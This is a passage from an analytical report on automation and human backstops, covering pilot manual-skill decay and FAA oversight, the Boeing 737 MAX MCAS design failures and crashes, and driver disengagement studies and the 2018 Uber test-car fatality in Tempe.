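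*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (2024), an FAA-funded simulator study, examined the thinking skills in more detail. It compared three groups of eight airline pilots. One group was flying regularly, one had not flown for 6 to 12 months, and one had not flown for 12 to 24 months. Knowledge of how the automated systems work and interact seemed to fade more than other knowledge. Gathering information, combining it and making estimates seemed more vulnerable than planning or communicating.

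This suggests that pilots can lose the kind of knowledge that the Asiana crew lacked. But the study measured time away from flying, and a pilot who stops flying also stops using the automation. A pilot who flies every week with the autopilot on may keep that knowledge while losing other kinds. The groups were small, and the researchers found that time away did not explain all the decline.

In *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, Leonidov (2025) counted 73 incidents and accidents from 2010 to 2024 in which airline crews lost control in flight. In 41 of them, the reports cited poor manual flying, slow recognition of what the aircraft was doing or wrong control inputs. That category is too broad to measure skill decay, because pilots can also make wrong inputs when they are surprised or were never taught the right ones. Leonidov also calculates how often pilots should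 practise, based on a 30% decline in thinking skills over four months. He attributes this figure to Casner and colleagues, but it is not in their paper, and they did not retest anyone over time. His recommended intervals therefore have little evidence behind them.

### The 2016 audit

After the Asiana crash and other accidents, members of Congress asked the Inspector General to examine the FAA's oversight. The auditors visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81, and found that two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. Its managers admitted their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them.

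In a sample of only nine airlines, two could represent anything from a handful of the 81 airlines to about half of them. But the auditors also found that only two of the nine analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot, so most would not have known how much manual flying practice their pilots were getting.

Training did not make up for this. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans that the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring, which is most of a pilot's job in cruise. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes said how long pilots should spend flying by hand. One pilot who conducted official evaluations said that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to reduce the chance of a mistake. This is sensible in a test, but it means the test measures the pilot and the autopilot together.

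The auditors recommended that the FAA define ways to measure how well pilots monitor and set standards for judging whether they get enough training in manual flying. The FAA agreed to set the training standards but only partly agreed to the monitoring recommendation. It offered guidance on pilots' monitoring duties but declined to base training on metrics.

### What the rules require

In January 2013, before the audit, the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand both in training and on ordinary flights. The auditors found that the FAA had not checked whether airlines followed this advice.

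That November, the FAA issued a training rule with more force. As Lowy (2016), in *Government not ensuring airline pilots' skills are sharp*, explains, the rule was partly a response to a crash near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009 that killed 50 people. The crew had let the aircraft slow down, and when a stall warning shook the controls, the captain pulled back instead of lowering the nose. The rule required simulator training in several skills that had been missing in that accident or on Air France 447:

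- preventing and recovering from upsets, in which an aircraft gets into an unsafe position or speed that could lead to loss of control
- recovering from a stall
- flying slowly, just above the speed at which the stall warning sounds
- coping with a loss of reliable airspeed
- flying departures and arrivals by hand

Airlines had until 2019 to comply. Air France had already added simulator sessions in the summer of 2009, covering unreliable airspeed, high-altitude flying in alternate law and approaches to a stall.

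Leonidov reports that upset training has been mandatory since 2019, both for pilots learning a new aircraft type and in regular refresher training. At the end of 2025, however, the rules still did not require manual flying practice more often than the annual proficiency checks. In 2013 the European regulator, EASA, had recommended manual flying on suitable flights, and the FAA repeated similar advice in 2017. Going into 2026, pilots had to practise some emergencies in a simulator, but how much they flew by hand on everyday flights still depended largely on their airline's policy and their own choice.

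Upset training can teach pilots skills they never had, and the lack of such skills was the main problem on Air France 447. It is less suited to maintaining skills that fade within months. A brief annual check may also miss this decline if pilots prepare for it.

### Weighing lost skill against errors prevented

Airline accident rates fell as automation spread, and even critics of pilots' reliance on it accept that it helped. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said that the Asiana crew had relied too much on systems they did not fully understand, but that automation had made aviation safer, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014). The Office of Inspector General also says that better automation, and better training in using it, contributed to the country's safety record.

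In Casner and colleagues' simulator study, altitude errors during hand-flown arrivals averaged between about 730 and 970 feet, and two aircraft may be separated vertically by only 1,000 feet. An autopilot that prevents even a few such errors across thousands of flights a day could easily save more lives than are lost because pilots have become less skilled at flying by hand.

The accident rate reflects both pilots and automation, so it could fall even while pilots became worse at taking over. Engines, terrain warnings and crew training also improved over the same period, so automation cannot account for the whole decline. An airline can keep its autopilots and still give pilots more practice, so it is more useful to know how much that practice helps than how much automation has reduced accidents.

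Suppose pilots face an unexpected takeover once in 100,000 flights, and that practice reduces the share of takeovers ending in an accident from one in 10 to one in 20. Practice would then prevent one accident in every 2 million flights. If pilots stayed in practice by hand-flying one flight in 20, they would hand-fly 100,000 flights for each accident prevented, so the practice would be worthwhile only if flying by hand added less than one accident per 100,000 hand-flown flights. If takeovers became ten times rarer, that limit would fall to one per million. As automation improves, practising on passenger flights becomes harder to justify and simulators become more attractive.

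Flight recorder data could replace these invented figures. The recorders already register when the autopilot disconnects, so airlines could count unplanned disconnections to see how often pilots have to take over, then check how often crews lost control of speed or altitude afterwards. The rate of lost control might rise even if skill stayed the same, because better automation could leave pilots with only the hardest failures. To rule this out, researchers would need to give pilots the same unannounced simulator failure every few years.

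An airline could test the effect of practice more directly by randomly assigning some pilots extra hand flying, others extra simulator sessions and the rest their usual routine, then giving them all an unexpected simulated airspeed failure a year later. The airline could also estimate the errors that automation prevents by comparing hand-flown and automated approaches at the same airports in similar weather. Without matching the weather, hand flying would look safer than it is, because pilots tend to fly by hand in easy conditions. Both studies depend on airlines knowing how much their pilots fly by hand, and seven of the nine airlines in the 2016 audit had not analysed their data to find out.

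## 2011 to 2026: The Boeing 737 MAX and the protections left out of it

Boeing designed the 737 MAX with new software that could push the nose down on its own. It assumed that pilots would recognize and correct a fault in this software within about four seconds, but most of them did not know the software existed. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. The pilots' lack of information mattered more here than skill decay.

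The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. It gives one party's judgments, and some of its language is heated, but it quotes Boeing's emails and test records at length and includes Boeing's replies.

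### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a competitor from scratch, so it put larger, more efficient engines on the 737, a design from 1967. The 737 sits low, and its existing engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing mounted the new ones higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack.

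The problem first appeared in the wind-up turn, a test in which the pilot tightens a turn at high speed by pulling back on the control column. The column should resist more as the pilot pulls harder, but on the MAX the resistance slackened. US rules require a smooth response. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings. When that did not solve the problem, it chose software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

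When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots normally raise or lower the nose with the elevator, a hinged panel along the stabilizer's rear edge. They move the stabilizer to trim the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without constant pressure on the control column. If the stabilizer is far enough out of position, it can overpower the elevator.

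The first version of MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. Then test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because the stabilizer has less effect in slower air. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and the regulators of nine other countries or regions, describes a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one. It raises the possibility that poor communication was partly why nobody dealt with the consequences.

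### The missing protections

Boeing had already built a version of MCAS for the KC-46 military tanker. That version and the older 737s had several protections that the MAX lacked.

| Protection | Earlier arrangement | 737 MAX when it entered service in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Second condition for activation | The first version of MCAS also needed a high G-force | A high angle of attack was enough |
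| Second sensor | The tanker's MCAS used at least two | MCAS used one on each flight |
| Pulling back on the column | Stopped MCAS on the tanker and automatic nose-down trim on older 737s | Did not stop MCAS |
| Separate cutout switches | One switch on older 737s stopped only automatic trim | Either switch stopped all electric trim |
| Alert when the sensors disagree | Standard on 737s from 2006 | Did not work on more than 80% of aircraft |
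| Description in the crew manual | Boeing's material referred to MCAS until 2016 | None |
| Simulator training | In 2015 the FAA expected to require some, because of other systems | None |

The first version of MCAS required a high G-force, the extra weight a pilot feels in a tight turn, as well as a high angle-of-attack reading. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor cannot produce G-force, so a false reading would not have activated this version in ordinary flight. But an aircraft slowing towards a stall doesn't produce a high G-force, and The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that Boeing dropped the requirement when it extended MCAS to low speeds.

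That left MCAS dependent on a single sensor, a small vane that swings with the airflow. The MAX has one on each side of the nose, and MCAS alternated between them from flight to flight. Birds and ground equipment can damage the vanes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 damaged on US aircraft since the early 1990s. In at least 25 cases in the United States, Canada and Europe, the damage led to cockpit alerts or emergencies.

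Under FAA guidance, the failure of one component should not cause a catastrophe. Boeing expected the pilots to act as a backstop by quickly correcting a false activation of MCAS. It therefore did not rate a false activation as severe enough to require a second sensor, and left that backstop out.

In December 2015, a Boeing engineer who also checked designs on the FAA's behalf as an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor's reading was wrong. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it had no such protection. Participants in a review meeting that month decided that a false reading did not justify a redesign, partly because other systems would also be reacting to it.

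On older 737s, a pilot who pulled back on the column tripped a switch that stopped automatic nose-down trim. MCAS bypassed this switch because a pilot in a wind-up turn is already pulling back when the software is supposed to act. Boeing's KC-46 tanker also had a version of MCAS, but its pilots could stop it by pulling back, so Boeing had at least one working design that kept this protection.

To stop the automatic trim, MAX pilots had to use two cutout switches beside the throttles. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that Boeing had rewired these switches. On older 737s, one switch stopped the automatic trim but left the pilots' own electric trim working. On the MAX, either switch disconnected both kinds of trim, and the pilots then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand. The old checklist told pilots to use both switches, so the old wiring would have helped only a crew that understood the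 fault well enough to depart from the checklist.

The disagree alert should have come on when the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. In 2015 Boeing's supplier corrected an unrelated error in a way that made the alert work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which fewer than 20% had. Boeing tested the correction but missed this side effect. It discovered the problem in August 2017 and postponed the repair until 2020, without telling airlines or the FAA. A year after discovering the problem, its manual for Lion Air still described the alert as working. Boeing and the FAA did not consider the alert critical to safety. A working alert would not have stopped MCAS, but it might have led mechanics to the faulty sensor before the first crash.

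### Manuals and training

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous model, the 737 NG, to switch to the MAX with training that required no time in a simulator. The FAA classes such training as Level B, and it can consist of lectures or computer lessons followed by a test. Pilots could complete the final course in about two hours.

Simulator time is expensive for airlines, so the promise helped Boeing sell aircraft. In December 2011 Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably. The MAX's chief project engineer told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that Level B training was a "design objective".

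MCAS threatened that objective. According to the minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, if the company emphasized MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". The group decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, which already adjusted the stabilizer on older 737s.

On the morning of 30 March 2016, the heads of the MAX programme approved the more powerful version of MCAS. A few hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the crew manual, writing that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official who approved the request did not know about the redesign, and committee staff could not establish whether the technical pilot knew.

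In a settlement with the Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. In March 2022, a jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, of fraud.

### The four-second assumption

The four seconds came from FAA guidance, which allows pilots about one second to recognize a trim fault and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting these figures and could not establish their basis. It noted that pilots in accidents may take much longer. It accepted that the standards had served the industry well for decades, but questioned whether they suited aircraft in which one failure can set off several alarms.

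MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second. In four seconds it would move

4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees

or less than half of its 2.5-degree limit. It would reach the limit after about 9.3 seconds. At the same rate, the first version would have reached its own limit of 0.6 degrees in just over two seconds, so a pilot who reacted in four seconds and one who reacted in ten would have faced the same movement. After the redesign, the slower pilot would face more than twice as much. Boeing had made the outcome depend much more on how quickly the crew acted.

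Boeing already had some evidence that crews could be slow to respond. In November 2012, two of its test pilots faced a runaway stabilizer during a wind-up turn in a simulator. One responded in about four seconds with help from a colleague, while the other took more than ten and judged the result "catastrophic" because he could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. An engineer asked whether Boeing should treat the fault as catastrophic, on the assumption that not every pilot would recognize it in time, but Boeing kept the lower rating.

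Boeing recorded the slow response in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. Committee staff found no sign that the company had told the FAA about it, and no rule required it to. The two executives who led the MAX programme said they had not known.

One slow pilot out of two is very weak evidence about pilots in general. At 95% confidence, it is compatible with a miss rate from about 1% to 99%. The test also used a demanding high-speed manoeuvre that most airline passengers will never experience. In another respect it was too easy, because the pilots did not face the false warnings that a faulty sensor would produce, including a stall warning that shook the column and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The NTSB found that Boeing never tested how these warnings together would affect pilots.

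More testing would have been sensible after such an uncertain result. Boeing could have tested airline pilots who did not know about MCAS by giving them the whole failure without warning. Even if 20 pilots had all responded in time, the true miss rate could still have been about 14%. But if half had been too slow, as in the first test, Boeing could hardly have kept the design.

Boeing also assumed that repeated MCAS activations would be no worse than one. The FAA (2020) explains in its review of the redesigned aircraft why they were worse. If the false reading continued, MCAS reset whenever the pilot used the electric trim and released the switch. Five seconds later, it moved the stabilizer again by a fixed amount, regardless of the stabilizer's position. A pilot who responded with short bursts of trim could therefore end up further out of trim after each activation. When investigators reproduced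 the fault in a simulator, the column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot had not countered.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor's readings were off by 21 degrees, and neither the repair shop nor the installation test had caught the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the stall warning shook the captain's column throughout and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the spare seat told the crew to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely.

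The captain reported several warnings but did not mention that the crew had used the cutout switches, so the next crew didn't know about the one action that had worked. Their flight, Lion Air 610, left Jakarta the following morning. MCAS activated more than 20 times as the pilots countered it, and the aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard.

Within about a week, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to treat such a fault as a runaway stabilizer. The instructions did not name MCAS, though Boeing described it to airlines a few days later. In a December risk analysis, the FAA estimated that without a software fix the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, even assuming that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

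On 10 March 2019 the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. After MCAS pushed the nose down, the crew used the cutout switches, as the instructions required, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They restored the electric trim, and MCAS activated again. The aircraft dived into the ground six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard.

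The NTSB examined these two flights and the earlier one to Jakarta. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. If the true miss rate had been 1 in 100, the chance of losing two or more aircraft in three such failures would have been about 3 in 10,000. Other crews might have dealt with unrecorded false activations, which would make the two losses less surprising, but there would have to be many such cases for the assumption to be plausible.

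### Boeing's defence and the dispute over the Ethiopian crew

Boeing denied hiding MCAS. In a September 2020 letter to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it said its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about the software by name and had described it as new. It said it had also told the FAA that MCAS had been extended to work at low speeds, and that FAA staff had observed the final version during flight tests. A group of its engineers and pilots had considered repeated activation after a sensor failure and concluded that crews could manage it with familiar techniques.

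The FAA's draft review after the Lion Air crash supports part of this defence. It found no breach of the rules, although it did find gaps in the information Boeing had provided. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, so it was poorly placed to catch what the company's engineers had missed. The international reviewers found that some certification documents did not describe the low-speed version of MCAS. They also noted that following every rule doesn't ensure safety if the rules don't cover how complex systems interact.

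Boeing's explanation for the manuals is less convincing. Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, testified that the company wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft without burdening them with details of its systems. That is a reasonable principle for a manual, but the 2013 minutes mention cost, certification and training, not any benefit to pilots from leaving the information out.

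Investigators also disagreed about how much the Ethiopian crew had contributed to the crash. Ethiopia's final report, in December 2022, attributed it mainly to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the report had not adequately examined the crew's performance. It thought the pilots had used electric trim too little before disconnecting it, and had left engine power too high, which made the trim wheel harder to turn. It also thought an object, probably a bird, had hit the sensor, whereas the Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault.

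The NTSB was right to want a fuller account of the crew, because airlines need one to improve training. But its criticism is a weak defense of the design. The crew had received Boeing's new instructions and identified the right switches, yet still lost control. A system that requires a crew to take the right actions in the right order and at the right speed, amid several false alarms, needs a much better backstop than a crew with no simulator practice.

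### Past reliability and cost

MCAS had no record on airliners when the MAX entered service, so years of reliable operation cannot explain why Boeing left out its backstops. Boeing's confidence came partly from experience with the older 737 and its pilots. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), a review by experts who had not certified the aircraft, reports that the 737 NG had flown more than 190 million hours. None of those hours involved the MAX's version of MCAS.

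Pilots of older 737s had long had a procedure for a runaway stabilizer, and Boeing treated a false activation of MCAS as the same fault. But the stabilizer keeps moving in a typical runaway, while MCAS stopped and started, and the sensor failure that triggered it also set off several unrelated warnings. The combined record of the older 737s and their pilots was therefore weak evidence of how often pilots would miss this new fault.

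The evidence that cost influenced Boeing is more direct than it is for AECL, which left almost no documents explaining why it omitted interlocks from the Therac-25. Boeing's records contain repeated references to the price of training. In 2013 an engineer suggested giving the MAX a synthetic airspeed indicator, which calculates speed from other measurements and can expose a faulty reading. Boeing already used one on its 787. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, managers rejected the suggestion because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training.

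The committee quotes no document showing that anyone chose to use one angle-of-attack sensor to save money. The aircraft already carried two, so using both would have added no hardware cost. Comparing them might have required more software, testing and explanation to the FAA, but that is an inference.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed a model in 1997 that may explain how so many protections disappeared. In it, an organization works within three boundaries, beyond which it goes out of business, its staff have more work than they can accept, or accidents happen. Managers try to avoid financial failure and workers try to avoid excessive effort, and both pressures tend to move the organization towards the accident boundary. People may not know where that boundary is until they cross it.

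Rasmussen thought that systems with several layers of protection were especially prone to this. Removing one layer usually has no visible effect because the others still work. Each group can make a change that would be safe if the other groups' protections were intact, without knowing that those groups have made similar changes.

This fits several decisions on the MAX. The engineers who accepted a single sensor for MCAS relied on pilots to correct a false activation. The people who removed MCAS from the manual said pilots would hardly ever encounter it. The engineers who postponed the disagree alert did not consider it necessary for safety. The chief project engineer, who approved the design, later said he had not known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

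Other parts of the story fit Rasmussen's model less well. He was mainly describing gradual changes in everyday work, where people become bolder because nothing has gone wrong, but Boeing made most of these decisions before the MAX carried a passenger. It had also deliberately set the training limit and written it into a sales contract, so the limit was a requirement from the beginning. The model is also hard to test, because almost any accident at a company that has to limit spending can look like drift afterwards. To use the model, an organization would need to record which protections each group was relying on and check that they still existed.

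### The redesign

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and others had done so. It approved a return to service in November 2020. The FAA says the work took more than 60,000 hours of its staff's time, and it lists several changes to the aircraft:

- MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act on a false reading from one.
- It can activate only once each time the aircraft reaches a high angle of attack.
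- It stops moving the stabilizer while the pilots can still control the nose with the column.
- The two flight control computers monitor each other's trim commands and can shut down a wrong one.
- The disagree alert works on every MAX.

The FAA also required, more generally, that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system. Boeing and the FAA had found another, extremely unlikely computer failure that required the pilots to act in time, and they added the monitoring between computers to address it. The pilots are still a backstop, but the design no longer relies on their reaction time, which nobody had properly measured.

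When two sensors disagree, their readings don't show which one is wrong. This matters little for MCAS, because the software can stay off and the pilots can fly without it. A larger concern is a common-cause failure that makes both sensors give the same false reading. In November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed off Perpignan, France, after water froze inside two of its three angle-of-attack sensors and held them at nearly the same angle. Its computers used the readings from the two that agreed. The limits on how often and how far MCAS can move the stabilizer protect the aircraft even when both sensors are wrong.

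Pilots also received new procedures and a session in a full flight simulator. Boeing had recommended simulator training in January 2020, giving up the sales promise that had shaped the programme. The FAA's advisory board judged the redesigned aircraft safe to return to service but left some matters for later. It wanted Boeing to give the airspeed disagreement alert a more suitable priority, so pilots would know what to deal with first. It also recommended special training on the trim system for all 737 pilots, including those who did not fly the MAX.

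Congress changed the certification rules in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The law also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew alerting system, which helps pilots decide which warning to deal with first. The 737 is the only Boeing airliner without one. The FAA had exempted the original MAX after Boeing argued that adding one would be impractical and expensive.

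Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, when that deadline arrived. Congress exempted them but required two other improvements across the MAX fleet. One is a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. The other is a third source of angle-of-attack data, calculated from other measurements, which European regulators had also sought. New aircraft must have both one year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, and airlines must add them to existing aircraft within three years of the certification. The FAA had still not certified the MAX 10 at the start of 2026, so neither period had begun.

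## 2016 to 2026: Drivers and test operators who stopped watching the road

Drivers of partly automated cars know from warnings in the manual and on the screen that the car makes mistakes, whereas the pilots of the 737 MAX did not know about the software whose mistakes they were supposed to correct. But drivers have the problem Bainbridge described in 1983 of having to keep watching a machine that nearly always steers correctly, and they lack the training that a pilot or plant operator receives.

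### What the driver still has to do

SAE International, which writes engineering standards for vehicles, divides driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for the car ahead, is Level 1. A car that also keeps itself in the middle of the lane has partial driving automation, or Level 2. Volvo's Pilot Assist and Tesla's Autopilot are both Level 2. From Level 3 up, the car does all the driving within set conditions, though at Level 3 a person must still be available to take over.

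At Level 2 the driver is the backstop. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), a report on a fatal Tesla crash in California, the driver has to monitor the automation, follow the traffic, understand the system's limits and be available to take full control at all times. In many of the worst failures the software has not recognized the hazard, so the car can't warn the driver, and a driver who waits for an alarm can't act as the backstop.

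The manual for the Tesla in that crash contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limits. Owners also had to agree on screen to pay attention and keep their hands on the wheel. Tesla said the steering feature was for highways with a center divider and no cross traffic, but drivers could switch it on wherever the car detected lane markings. Two drivers in Florida, one in 2016 and one in 2019, died when their Teslas, with Autopilot on, hit trucks crossing the highway. The NTSB found that neither driver had reacted to the truck.

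### Month-long studies of drivers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent volunteers cars fitted with cameras for four weeks. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, followed ten people in a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reported that after a month the drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. IIHS later found errors in how its staff had coded the video, and the figure rose to more than three times after they recoded it.

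The corrected announcement adds that drivers became 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as they had been at the beginning, but that number seems to come from a different comparison. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same ten drivers again and found that in the last two weeks, the odds of having both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist were 17.4 times the odds when driving by hand and 9.6 times the odds in the first two weeks of Pilot Assist.

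Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 3.4 to 88 for the first and 2.7 to 33 for the second. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers together used Pilot Assist for only about an hour on the roads studied. They had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that time, or less than four minutes.

The 2024 paper added 19 drivers. Volvo dealers had updated the cars' software twice during the project, so the researchers split the 29 drivers into three groups. Group A drove before the updates, group B between them and group C after both. The table shows the share of time drivers spent doing something distracting with their hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. It covers only driving above 25 mph on controlled-access highways.

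| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Total hours of Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 2.6 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 3.0 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 25.9 |

At first, Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving by hand. By the second half of the month, they were more distracted with it. Group B kept their hands on the wheel almost constantly, but the share of time they spent on things like eating and grooming rose from about 1% to 24%. From the start, Group C were distracted for about a third of the time they used the system.

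Group C differed from the earlier groups in several ways. The researchers had begun recruiting people who drove at least 100 highway miles a week, and they emphasized the benefits of the systems in group C's training, whereas the earlier groups had heard more about the limits. Group C also drove after an update that made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent, yet its drivers were the most distracted. The study can't separate the effects of these differences. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, suggests that driving a lot on roads where the system works well may have made group C relax sooner.

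Not all the differences in the table are statistically significant. In weeks 3 and 4, all three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, but the difference was significant only for group B. For group C, it was significant only in the first two weeks. Drivers also chose when to switch the system on. If they did so mainly in light traffic, some of the extra distraction came at times when it was less dangerous.

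IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a second study, in which 14 people, all new to partial automation, drove a little over 12,000 miles in a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot on. At the time, the car checked drivers' attention only by sensing turning force on the steering wheel. If it sensed none for a while, it flashed a reminder. If the driver didn't respond, the warnings became louder and more urgent, and eventually the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

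The drivers set off 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel, and only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders rose by 26% per 1,000 miles, while escalations fell by 64%. Video showed that, around the time of each reminder, the drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and had both hands off the wheel. They also took their hands off again sooner after a reminder stopped. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before they had to touch the wheel, so an engineer who saw only the escalations might wrongly conclude that they had become much more attentive.

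The study had only 14 drivers, and one of them caused most of the lockouts, so the percentages could easily differ in a larger group. But the study shows that people can learn within a month to satisfy this kind of check without watching the road.

### The Tempe crash

Companies that test self-driving cars employ safety drivers to watch the road and take over when the car errs. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own driving system. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's sensors and cameras. The table includes what the Volvo's factory-fitted safety features would have done, according to Volvo's simulations.

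| Seconds before impact | What happened, or would have happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The safety driver looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Uber's system detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could now see her ahead |
| 2.5 | Volvo's collision warning would have sounded |
| 1.4 | Volvo's automatic braking would have begun |
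| 1.2 | Uber's system recognizes that a collision is imminent but holds back from braking |
| About 1 | The safety driver looks up |
| 0.2 | Uber's system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The safety driver starts to steer away |

Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It switched between classifying the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it switched, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path.

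When the software finally detected the danger, it waited a second before acting. Uber had programmed this delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms and to give the safety driver time to take over. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late, so the software did not brake hard, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Uber was relying on the safety driver in the emergencies its software handled worst.

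The car had left the factory with a system that could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's when they conflicted. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's path and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, restaged the crash with a real car and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

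Uber had also removed a second person from the car. Until the autumn of 2017, one employee sat behind the wheel and another sat beside them, noting unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the safety driver and installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, which let Uber run more cars. The safety driver would have found it much harder to watch television with a colleague in the next seat, though a colleague busy with a laptop might also have missed the pedestrian.

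The remaining protection was the safety driver's attention, but she was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time.

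She could still take over when the car alerted her. About 19 minutes before the crash, it signalled that its automated system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. In the crash itself, she had to notice the need to take over without an alert, and she did not do so in time.

The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Streaming a show at work is also a deliberate breach of the rules, unlike the gradual loss of attention in the laboratory experiments. But Uber had reason to expect such breaches. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone policy, even though supervisors rarely reviewed the video from the cars' driver-facing cameras. Nobody seems to have reviewed any video of this driver before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, had no disciplinary record and had received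 a performance award.

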